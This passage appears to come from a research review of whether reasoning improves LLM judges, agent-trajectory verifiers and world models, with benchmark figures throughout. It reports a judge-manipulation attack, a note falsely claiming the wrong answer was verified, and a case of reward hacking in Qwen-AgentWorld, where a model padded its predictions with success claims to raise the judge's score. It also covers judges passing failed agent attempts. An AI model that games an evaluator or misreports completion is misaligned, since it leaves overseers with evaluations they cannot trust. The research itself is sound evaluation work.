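With reasoning, GPT-5.6's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.2% over the three best-of-16 subjects with a single correct answer. Including instruction-following and programming cuts the gain from 16.8 points to 9.6 (78.1% to 87.7%). Accuracy in programming fell by about three questions out of 60, which could easily be chance. Still, that result doesn't look like the large coding gains that the small Qwen3 models made. GPT-5.6 was already right on 96% of JudgeBench's programming pairs without reasoning, so it had little to gain there. Its 1.8-point gain on LLMBar is smaller than the standard error of the difference,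 which is about 2.2 points if we treat the two runs as independent.

Reasoning probably improved GPT-5.6's verdicts on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. Without reasoning, the model scored 90% on the benchmark's mathematics pairs, 84% on knowledge and 77% on logic. Mathematics and programming make up about a quarter of the benchmark, so perfect verdicts on both would have added only about two points of the 8.7-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from logic and knowledge. Logic alone could account for nearly all of the remainder, but only if reasoning had made almost every logic verdict right.

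One likely reason is that "knowledge" covers both recall and calculation. A question about the date of a treaty only requires recall, but a physics question may take several steps even when the judge knows the relevant law. That would fit the 26-point gain on graduate-level science. A small model may know too few of the facts for reasoning to help, though neither paper tests this directly.

### One verdict corrected and one spoiled

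Two of the verdicts excerpted in *Reasoning Is Not Free* show how reasoning can affect a judge's decision. The first concerns how many times 7 divides the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50, which the judge can check with Legendre's formula. The count is 8, because there are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and one of them, 49, contains 7 twice. Answer B undercounted the contribution of 49. Without reasoning, the judge preferred B because its explanations were more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation, found B's mistake and correctly chose A.

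The second is a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The benchmark's label favours answer B, which gave option D. Without reasoning, the judge chose B because it was more detailed and gave a single definite option. With reasoning, the judge criticised B for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and for a remark about the patient's dominant arm. It concluded that the right option was option I and chose answer A.

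Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that widens the evaluation and introduces irrelevant considerations. The complaints about the fork and the arm fit that description. But the judge also treated the wrong option as correct, and more reasoning could not supply the missing medical fact. The direct verdict doesn't deserve much credit either, because the judge chose the more detailed answer in both cases, and that answer happened to be right only in the second.

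In a third case, one answer gives iron oxide as the cause of Mars's red colour and the other gives copper oxide. The judge chose correctly with and without chain of thought, so the reasoning only made the verdict longer. Cases like this help explain the small gain on ordinary chat, where Qwen3-4B was already right 95% of the time.

### Preferences, tone and competing criteria

The clearest null result is for agreement with human raters. Subramanian compared the judges' scores with human ratings of how helpful 300 answers were. GPT-5.6's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order.

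Six other models scored higher, between 0.445 and 0.498, so noise in the human ratings is probably not the only limit on the lower scores. These six were *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options in a single pass and cannot write anything first. Their scores suggest that a judge can reach this level of agreement with people without reasoning. They don't show that direct judges agree better, because with only 300 answers the confidence intervals overlap.

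Reasoning also left most of GPT-5.6's bias against angry or sad answers in place. Subramanian used a published set of answers whose tone had been changed, and two models checked that the content was the same. When the better answer was made angry, GPT-5.6 kept its original verdict in only 9% of cases without reasoning and 14% with it. When the better answer was made sad, the figures were 21% and 31%. The instructions put correctness first and helpfulness last, so tone should rarely have changed the verdict.

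Reasoning reduces a judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first or second. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed 9.7% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with it. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same after a swap 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When they padded the worse answers with extra words, reasoning raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 73.9% to 83.5%. But when they attached an identity such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" to an answer in a difficult chat, that share fell slightly with reasoning, from 85.7% to 83.7%.

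Subramanian also tested an attack on the judge by adding a note to the wrong answer saying that someone had verified it against the reference solution. The note overturned 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it, so there was little to improve. It overturned 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts without reasoning. There are no figures for that model with reasoning, although developers would most need them for a small judge.

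Judging is also difficult because one answer can be better in one respect and worse in another. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multi-Crit*, where people compared pairs of answers to questions about images on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy, clarity or conciseness. A good judge should sometimes favour different answers to the same question, depending on the criterion. The study did not test any judge with its reasoning switched on and off, but its results allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

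| Material judged | GPT-4o | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, such as image captions | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.7% |
| Worked solutions in mathematics, science and puzzles | 69.8% | 77.9% | 80.9% |

These are different models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause, but the pattern matches that in the controlled tests. In every pair of worked solutions, both had reached the right result or both the wrong one, so the judges had to assess the quality of the argument instead of looking for the correct answer. The reasoning models were better at this too.

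In the same paper, Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that other groups had trained by GRPO to solve problems. The training made all three less sensitive than the original model to conflicts between criteria when judging worked solutions. It rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, so the models may have learned to look for one overall winner and then name it on every criterion. Writing a chain of thought without such training might not have this effect.

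### Small judges and large ones

In the November 2026 results, the smaller judge gained much more from reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B gained 18.4 points on JudgeBench and 17.4 on LLMBar, compared with 8.7 and 1.8 for GPT-5.6. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, Qwen3.5-4B gained 12.7 points and GPT-5.6 gained 5.1. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 without it.

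However, it started from a very weak baseline. Without reasoning, 43% of its JudgeBench verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, so content can have had little influence on many of them. The test also stopped its chain of thought at 4,000 tokens and made it answer immediately. This cutoff affected 63% of the JudgeBench pairs, where its verdicts were 82.8% accurate, compared with 86.0% when it finished in time. On LLMBar the gap was much larger, 70.9% against 89.6%. The unfinished cases were probably harder, so a higher limit might not close the whole gap.

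Within the Qwen3 family, the relation between model size and gain is weaker. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the gains were 8.3 points for the smallest model, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. The RewardBench figures from Jayarao and colleagues show an average gain of about 10 points at each of three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, that average combines large gains in some categories with almost none in others. It gained 19 points on both ordinary chat and mathematics and code. On difficult chat and safety, it scored below 50% with or without reasoning, which is worse than guessing. So a judge's size alone doesn't predict the gain. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge can work out the verdict but would often get it wrong if it answered immediately. A very weak judge can't work out the verdict, and a very strong one is often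 right without reasoning.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning can sometimes make up for a model's smaller size. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs of responses to competitive programming tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length, averaged 65.6% accuracy over three kinds of task. Two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges, Skywork-Critic and Self-Taught, averaged 56.0% and 56.4%.

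But the judges in this comparison differ in model as well as in reasoning. The two large judges come from the older Llama 3.1 family, and most of the judges that Jiang and colleagues class as "non-thinking" still write a rationale before their verdict. The result shows that a newer model with long reasoning can beat a larger, older one with short reasoning.

The smaller model's lead also depended on the task. Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% and Self-Taught 57.4% when both responses were programs, but 54.1% and 51.7% when the responses were proposed test cases. To judge a test case, a model has to work out the correct output for a given input from the problem statement alone. Qwen3-14B scored 67.5% on this task, so reasoning could solve many of the cases, but apparently not in the 8-billion-parameter model.

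### What reasoning does to the score

Reasoning can make a verdict more accurate but its score less informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's distribution over ratings was much narrower after reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues report that scores from verifiers like ThinkPRM cluster near 0 and 1. They attribute this partly to reading the score from the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "no", because those probabilities tend to be very high or very low.

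The chain of thought itself probably adds to the effect. Once the text has stated that a step is wrong, the word "incorrect" is almost certain to follow. The remaining uncertainty then lies mostly in which chain the model happens to write, as in the earlier example of three conflicting chains. If $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $x$ is the input and $c$ is the chain of thought, the variance of the verdict splits into two parts:

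$$\text{Var}(v \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}(v \mid x, c)\big] + \text{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid x, c]\big)$$

The first part is the doubt that remains after a given chain, and the second is the disagreement between chains. When reasoning settles the verdict, the first part is close to zero. The second can be observed only if the judge writes several chains.

Suppose a judge passes one answer in 90% of its reasoning chains and a slightly worse answer in 60%. With one chain per answer, it ranks them correctly 36% of the time, ranks them wrongly 6% of the time, and ties them 58% of the time. Breaking ties at random gives the right order 65% of the time, and averaging five chains per answer raises this to 86%. A judge that answers without reasoning, and gives "pass" token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, would rank them correctly after one run on each answer. But on questions that need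 working out, its probabilities are less likely to be right.

Ties also depend heavily on the scale. In an early version of the best-of-16 test, Subramanian had the judges score answers from 1 to 6. GPT-5.6 gave the top score to an average of 14.6 of the 16 answers without reasoning and 12.4 with it. On the scale from 1 to 100, the averages were 3.7 and 3.0, so reasoning reduced ties slightly on both scales. The wider scale also raised accuracy without reasoning from 50.0% to 78.1%, a larger gain than reasoning then added.

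Jiang and colleagues also found many ties when they used a five-point scale. When Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, scored two programs separately, it gave the correct one a higher score in 38.7% of pairs, a lower score in 9.7% and the same score in 51.6%. It was right in 80% of the pairs where the scores differed. Breaking ties at random would bring its overall accuracy to about 64%, compared with 71% when it saw both programs together.

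The calibration figures also argue against a general rule that reasoning makes scores all-or-nothing. Subramanian had each generative judge write down a probability with its verdict, then sorted these into ten groups and compared them with how often the judge was right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

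Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. GPT-5.6 had an ECE of 0.075 without reasoning and 0.038 with it, where lower is better. The comparison is imperfect because the figure without reasoning also covers two benchmarks that the reasoning version was not tested on. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning had an ECE of 0.087, the worst among the generative judges. Jev 1.14, a decision model that writes no text, had the best ECE overall, at 0.019.

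Overconfidence alone can't explain Opus's high ECE. A judge that always claimed complete certainty would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong verdicts, which for Opus was about 0.07. Opus's actual ECE was higher, so it must have stated too little confidence in some of its verdicts.

The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, supports the same conclusion. For a judge that was always certain, it would equal the error rate. With reasoning, Opus scored 0.061 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.068, both below their error rates of about 0.09. The probabilities they wrote after reasoning therefore still reflected useful uncertainty. The clustering that Khalifa and colleagues describe arises when developers read the judge's score from the probability of the final word.

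A well-calibrated judge can still fail to rank its verdicts usefully. If it gave every verdict a 0.93 probability of being correct, and was right 93% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores couldn't be used to tell which verdicts to trust.

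## Judging whether an agent completed its task

Chain-of-thought reasoning helps less reliably in judging whether an agent completed its task than in judging a single answer. Unlike a single answer, which the judge sees in full, an agent's record may run to hundreds of steps, most of them irrelevant, and the deciding fact may be one line in a log or missing altogether. In two direct comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy by less than two percentage points on web tasks and by 2 to 10 points on desktop tasks, and one of the best judges of coding agents outputs a single token with no reasoning before it.

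### What the judge receives and returns

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to London. The judge receives the request, the agent's actions (clicks, typed text or commands) and the result of each one, usually as screenshots, page text or terminal output. It may also receive the final state and the agent's closing message. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the flight example to explain why the judge needs more than the end of the record. A last page confirming the booking doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date and time, so the judge has to check those on an earlier screen.

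Judges differ in how much of the record they receive. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge of web tasks, the Universal Verifier, and compares its inputs with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge. The table adds the judges from two papers discussed above.

| Judge | Actions | Observations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
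| WebVoyager's | None | All screenshots, or the last 30 | Success or failure |
| WebJudge | All | The most relevant screenshots | Success or failure |
| Universal Verifier | All | The most relevant screenshots for each criterion | Process score, outcome and diagnosis |
| Subramanian's | All, with excerpts of the agent's reasoning | Text of the final page | Probability of success, plus two yes/no labels |
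| SWE-RM | All, plus the final patch | All tool output | Score from one YES/NO token |

The screenshots that show whether an agent completed its task are hard to find when a judge receives every screenshot at once, and may be missing when it receives only the last few. The Universal Verifier turns the request into a list of criteria, then picks out the screenshots relevant to each.

It also scores process (how well the agent worked) separately from outcome (whether the user got what they wanted). An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. An agent that buys the product but adds a warranty nobody requested also fails on outcome, and loses some process marks.

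Many judges write an analysis before the verdict. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge must explain in detail why the trajectory succeeds or fails, then answer TRUE or FALSE.

### Passing attempts that failed

An agent may identify a customer, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking even though the booking command returned an error. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) use the term *over-crediting* for a judge's mistake of passing such an attempt. They argue that this is more serious than failing a successful attempt, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only requires a retry. The difference is smaller in training, where a false fail can waste a whole group of attempts.

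Judges often pass failed attempts. Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of them and WebJudge at least 22%, compared with 1% to 8% for the Universal Verifier. WebJudge ran on o4-mini, a reasoning model, so reasoning alone evidently doesn't prevent this error. The Universal Verifier used a newer model than the other two, but Rosset and colleagues credit its design, and report that better criteria accounted for about half of its improvement in agreement with people. They also found that when a model wrote and applied the criteria in the same call, it tailored them to whatever the agent had done, so the Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it is given the trajectory.

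A judge can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in its input, however much it reasons. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that leave the reply unchanged. Since these faults didn't change the judge's input, it must have flagged the same runs just as often without them. When shown the steps and told to check each one, the same model flagged every fault in those categories and none of 100 correct runs. The second test changed both the evidence and the instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

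Another remedy is to inspect the environment as well as the record. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language model judge passed 27.9% of failed attempts on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 15.4% on its Android counterpart. A verifier that ran its own checks in the environment passed 13.9% and 7.7%. Part of this reduction occurred because the verifier reached no verdict on about a fifth of the attempts, and these were counted as failures.

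A judge can gather good evidence, reason to the correct conclusion and still give the wrong verdict. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access checked whether an agent had migrated customer records correctly. It counted the rows, checked the IDs and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success. But its instructions included an expert's claim that the agent had failed, so it deferred to the expert and answered "no" with a confidence of 0.7.

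A better rubric may help a judge. Quinn and colleagues used trajectories with known outcomes to improve the rubric of a 7-billion-parameter judge, and the judge's false-pass rate on customer-service tasks fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. That is a difference of only three trajectories, from about nine wrong passes to six.

### The same judge with reasoning on and off

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories with expert labels. No judge in the original study exceeded 70% precision, and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. In November 2026, Subramanian tested newer judges on 292 of these trajectories, of which 92 were successful. The table compares GPT-5.6 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning effort. F1 combines precision and recall.

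| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Recall | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| AUROC | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| F1 for unintended side effects | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| F1 for needless repetition | 87.5% | 88.6% |

These percentages correspond to the model recognising 58 successes and wrongly passing 17 failures without reasoning. With reasoning, it recognised 60 successes and wrongly passed 14 failures. This net gain of five correct verdicts raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.2%. The same model had gained 8.7 points on JudgeBench's pairs of answers.

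The difference in AUROC could easily be due to chance. Two other judges in the test differed by 0.012, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.007 to 0.032. One of them, pplx-decider, can't write any text before its verdict, yet its AUROC of 0.921 was slightly higher than GPT-5.6's with reasoning. The inputs may have limited how much reasoning could help, because the judges received no screenshots and only a shortened text of the final page.

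*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 305 desktop tasks, divided into an average of 9.2 subgoals per task that the agent must complete in order. For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The judge had to produce the same labels after receiving the entire trajectory in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots.

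The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol from smallest to largest, each tested at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often each correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end. Human annotators scored 95.6%.

| Reasoning effort | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Low | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Medium | 85.1% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
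| High | 84.0% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Extra high | 87.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Maximum | 91.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

All three models did best at maximum effort, but a small amount of reasoning sometimes lowered scores. Terra scored 2.4 points lower at low effort than without reasoning, and medium effort didn't fully make up the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small budget may cut the reasoning short. Sol's gain of 10.3 points is partly due to its low score without reasoning, which was below that of Terra, a smaller model.

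Terra's results may also help explain the small gain on AgentRewardBench. Subramanian used GPT-5.6 at medium effort. The service didn't disclose which size it was running, but the paper's cost estimates assume it was Terra. If it was, higher effort might have produced a larger gain.

Reasoning made one kind of label worse, namely whether a subgoal was feasible. Sol's F1 on this label fell from 67.5% without reasoning to 61.9% at maximum effort. Annotators judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol judged it infeasible in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. If an agent is looking for a menu option that doesn't exist, for example, a judge that reasons for longer may be more likely to think of somewhere the option could be. Human annotators also agreed less on feasibility than on completion.

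The comparison may understate the value of writing something down, because even with reasoning off, the judge wrote about 2,000 tokens of step labels per task, and its later labels could build on earlier ones.

### Training a judge to read every screenshot

SEAgent, a system in which a computer-use agent teaches itself to use unfamiliar software, depends on a judge called the World State Model. This judge goes through the screenshots in order and analyses each step before deciding whether the agent succeeded. It also marks the steps that went wrong. The judge is a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model fine-tuned on only 860 evaluations by GPT-4o, all of tasks in the Chrome browser. The table gives its precision and that of models without this training.

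| Judge | Screenshots | AgentRewardBench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Last only | 68.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | All | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last only | 64.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last only | 64.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| World State Model | All | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The full sequence helped GPT-4o, especially on OSWorld, but made the untrained Qwen models much worse. The paper attributes this to too little pretraining on long series of high-resolution screenshots, which also brought the models close to their input limit. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT-4o.

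The judge's quality had a large effect on the agent's performance. In the code editor VS Code, the agent completed 13.0% of tasks before training. It completed 11.6% after GRPO training with the untrained 72-billion-parameter judge, and 34.8% after training with the World State Model.

It is unclear how much of this comes from reasoning, because the paper doesn't test a version of the World State Model that gives its verdict without reasoning first. The 860 examples taught the model to reason step by step, but also to handle long inputs and imitate GPT-4o's judgements. The closest test removed the training on describing how the screen changes, which lowered precision by 2.5 points on AgentRewardBench and 2.8 on OSWorld.

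### SWE-RM, a strong judge without reasoning

SWE-RM, a model built by Shum and colleagues to judge coding agents, is the best evidence that a judge can work without reasoning. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It receives the full transcript and the final patch but, unlike SWE-World's reward model, no reference patch. It is then asked whether the assistant resolved the request, and it outputs a single YES or NO token.

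Using the verifier to select one of 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The best competing verifier, which writes and runs tests, reached 54.6% with Flash and 67.6% with Max.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on real tests:

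$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

When the reward combines SWE-RM's score with the test results, two failed attempts might earn 0.2 and 0.6 instead of the same reward, so the policy can learn from a group with no successes. The policy trained this way resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. Three points is within the usual variation between runs, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. With SWE-RM's score as the only reward, results on those four were about the same as with tests alone. Training with a badly calibrated judge, which had been trained on 5,000 examples, gave far worse results. The policy scored 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% with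 SWE-RM alone.

Shum and colleagues also tested which features of the training made the judge good:

- **Amount of data.** A judge trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single failed attempt with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice. Selection improved little beyond 25,000.
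- **Balance.** Two successes for every failure gave a calibration error of 0.080 on Flash's attempts, while one success for every eight failures gave 0.349. Selection barely changed, at 62.0% and 60.2%.
- **Input length.** With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the judge could score only 12.5% of Max's trajectories, and selection reached 67.4%. With 256,000 it could score all of them and reached 74.4%.
- **Source of attempts.** Mixing attempts by the Qwen models with attempts by Claude improved AUROC over either source alone.

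The input-length result suggests that giving the judge the whole record can matter as much as how the judge processes it. The data result makes it more likely that a shortage of training examples explains part of the 13-point gap in SWE-World, although the two judges have different inputs.

Shum and colleagues did not train a version of SWE-RM that reasons, so their results don't show whether reasoning would improve it further. SWE-World's comparison covers only judges given a reference patch. There appears to be no published test that compares coding-agent judges with and without reasoning when the judges have no reference patch.

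### Judging progress before the end

Some judges score every step, which lets an agent compare possible actions before it has finished. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, built a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. In an expert's trajectory, progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the halfway step counts as 0.5. In trajectories made of random actions, it is generally 0. The error depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true progress:

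$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A perfect judge scores 0, and one whose predictions are unrelated to progress scores about 0.71.

| Method | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without reasoning | Qwen3-14B | 0.424 |
| Judge with reasoning | Qwen3-14B | 0.349 |
| Judge with medium reasoning | gpt-oss-20b | 0.322 |
| StateFactory with medium reasoning | gpt-oss-20b | 0.297 |
| Model trained on all five environments | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.282 |

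Reasoning reduced Qwen3-14B's error in all five environments, most in the science experiments (from 0.542 to 0.371) and least in the household tasks (from 0.395 to 0.370). In its reasoning traces, the model keeps track of the current state and the goal. More reasoning didn't necessarily help, since gpt-oss-20b's error was 0.324 at low effort and 0.322 at medium.

Shen and colleagues' StateFactory method uses a language model to convert each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table, and to describe the goal in the same form. A separate program then measures how similar the two descriptions are. Using raw observations instead of these object lists gave an error of 0.57, and using plain-text summaries gave 0.43.

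StateFactory's accuracy depends on reasoning as well as structure, because the language model still reasons when it builds the description. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, turning on the model's thinking mode lowered StateFactory's error from 0.36 to 0.30. With thinking mode off, StateFactory did worse than the same model acting as an ordinary judge with reasoning.

An agent that used StateFactory's scores to rank its next actions completed 56.0% of household tasks, up from 34.3% without progress scores, and 35.0% of science tasks, up from 22.6%. Shen and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent guided by a reasoning judge in this experiment, so the results don't show whether such a judge would have helped as much.

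A small trained model that doesn't reason has the lowest error in the table, but it was trained on about 350,000 trajectories from the same environments. Models trained on one environment transferred badly to the others. The one trained on household tasks had an error of 0.212 on those tasks and 0.542 on the science experiments, where Qwen3-14B with reasoning had an error of 0.371 without any training on the task.

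## Predicting what an environment or program will do next

Letting SWE-World's world model reason before each prediction barely changed the agent's resolve rate. In DreamGym, a simulator for training web and shopping agents, removing the reasoning lowered the agents' success by six to eight points. But DreamGym's model also decides whether the agent succeeded, so some of that loss may come from worse judging. Several other recent world models predict well after reasoning, but the published comparisons either change the training method along with the reasoning or include only models that reason.

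### How a text world model learns and how researchers score it

Training data for a world model needs no human labels. Every recording of an agent at work already contains the right answers, because the environment's real reply follows each action. Developers cut a trajectory into single steps, and each step gives one example: the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$ are the input, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$ is the target. A direct-answer model learns by making the recorded reply more probable, which means minimising

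$$-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

A model that reasons first also needs a chain of thought $c$ to learn from, and the recordings contain none. DreamGym's developers, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, solve this in the same way as SWE-World's, with explanations that another language model writes from the real outcome. The world model then learns both texts:

$$-\log p_\theta(c \mid h_t, a_t) \;-\; \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c)$$

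In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, so training doesn't require explanations from another source. The reward depends only on how close the model's final prediction is to the recorded reply.

It is harder to define when a predicted reply is close enough to the real one than when a verdict is correct. Exact match suits text games with fixed wording, but it would mark a terminal simulator wrong for predicting process number 42731 when the real one was 18204. *Qwen-AgentWorld* therefore sorts the content of a reply into three kinds. Anything that follows from the session, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that existed before the session and never appeared in it, such as the installed version of a compiler, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and process numbers need a valid format and a sensible range.

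The method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, called RWML, uses a cheaper test. A separate embedding model $E$ turns the predicted and the real reply into vectors, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two point in nearly the same direction:

$$1 - \cos\big(E(\hat o_{t+1}), E(o_{t+1})\big) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.2 for household tasks and 0.4 for the replies of simulated customers, which vary more. This measure works poorly on structured data, because a missing field in a database record barely changes the vector. For tool responses, the researchers measured word overlap instead.

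### DreamGym with its reasoning removed

DreamGym's world model, made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, predicts a short list of what is on a web page, such as products and buttons, and leaves out the raw HTML. Its input includes the history, the task and a few similar steps retrieved from a store of past experience. The model writes a chain of thought and then gives the next state and a reward, which is 1 only at the end of a successful attempt.

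*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* reports how removing one part at a time affected the trained agents. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites.

| Simulator | Success on WebShop | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without retrieved experience | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without newly generated tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |
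| Without reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |

Removing reasoning lowered the WebShop result by 8.1 points, more than removing either of the other parts did. On WebArena, removing it lowered the success rate by 6.0 points, the same as removing the generated tasks. The WebArena success rates are consistent with 22 and 12 successes in 165 tasks. With that many tasks, the difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is only suggestive evidence that reasoning helped.

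GPT-4o also rated 100 simulated trajectories from 0 to 2 for consistency, diversity, informativeness and freedom from invented facts. Without reasoning, the predicted states became less informative and contained more factual errors. Consistency depended more on the interaction history, without which the simulation drifted away from earlier events.

These ratings suggest that reasoning improved the predicted states. They don't show that better states caused the whole gain in agent success, because the simulator also uses the same chain of thought to decide the reward. If the agent buys a blue shirt for a customer who asked for a navy one, a simulator that answers directly might predict the order confirmation perfectly and still reward the purchase, and the agent would learn to ignore the colour. Removing the reasoning only for the state would separate the two effects, but the published ablation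 removes it for both.

A simulator without reasoning was still useful on WebShop. The complete simulator's 63.9% matches the paper's main result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent trained with GRPO. The same agent scored 35.1% after imitating real trajectories and 65.0% after reinforcement learning in the real shop. Training in the simulator without reasoning gave 55.8%, about two thirds of the way from the first score to the second. The simulator without reasoning was less useful on WebArena. The complete simulator's 13.3% there matches the result for a 3-billion-parameter agent, which scored 7.3% after training on the real websites. Training in the simulator without reasoning also gave 7.3%.

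Reasoning may have mattered in DreamGym and not in SWE-World because SWE-World's agent can check a doubtful output against the project's real files, while every page in DreamGym comes from the model. The SWE-World test also measured how well an already trained agent worked with the predictions, while the DreamGym test measured how well agents learned from them and from rewards produced by the same model.

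### Qwen-AgentWorld adds reasoning in the second stage

The order of training in *Qwen-AgentWorld* looks like a natural experiment. Alibaba's Qwen Team first trained its models on recorded actions and the environment's replies, without any reasoning, drawing on a collection of more than 10 million trajectories. The second stage added chains of thought. A general-purpose reasoning model made three predictions for each of 10,250 steps, another model picked the best of the three, and the team kept the 7,094 that were good enough. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which 90% of the reward came from a language-model judge that compared each prediction with the real reply, and the rest came from programmatic checks.

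The third stage produced a small case of reward hacking. The model began adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the simulation more accurate. The programmatic checks limited this, and the team also gave the judge only the predicted reply, not the chain of thought.

To test the models, the team collected 2,170 steps from real environments and had GPT-5.2 score each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 100, for the smaller of the two models (35 billion parameters) and for its baseline, a general-purpose model of the same size.

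| Domain | What the model predicts | Baseline | Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A tool's response, such as database records | 57.87 | 64.79 |
| Search | Search results and page text | 25.98 | 36.69 |
| Terminal | Printed output and prompt | 46.13 | 53.96 |
| Software engineering | File contents, edits and command output | 47.58 | 65.63 |
| Android | The next screen, as text | 53.18 | 58.17 |
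| Web | The next page, as text | 47.10 | 49.55 |
| Desktop | Windows and application state, as text | 56.27 | 65.92 |
| Overall | | 47.73 | 56.39 |

The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 58.71 overall, compared with 54.74 for its baseline and 58.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. It scored only 37.82 on search, although no other model scored higher.

These gains measure the value of training on environments, not of reasoning by itself, because every model in the comparison that had a thinking mode ran with it on. The Qwen Team reports no run with thinking off, in the main results or the appendices. It also gives no separate scores for the model after the first stage, which would at least show how well it predicted before it learned to reason about environments.

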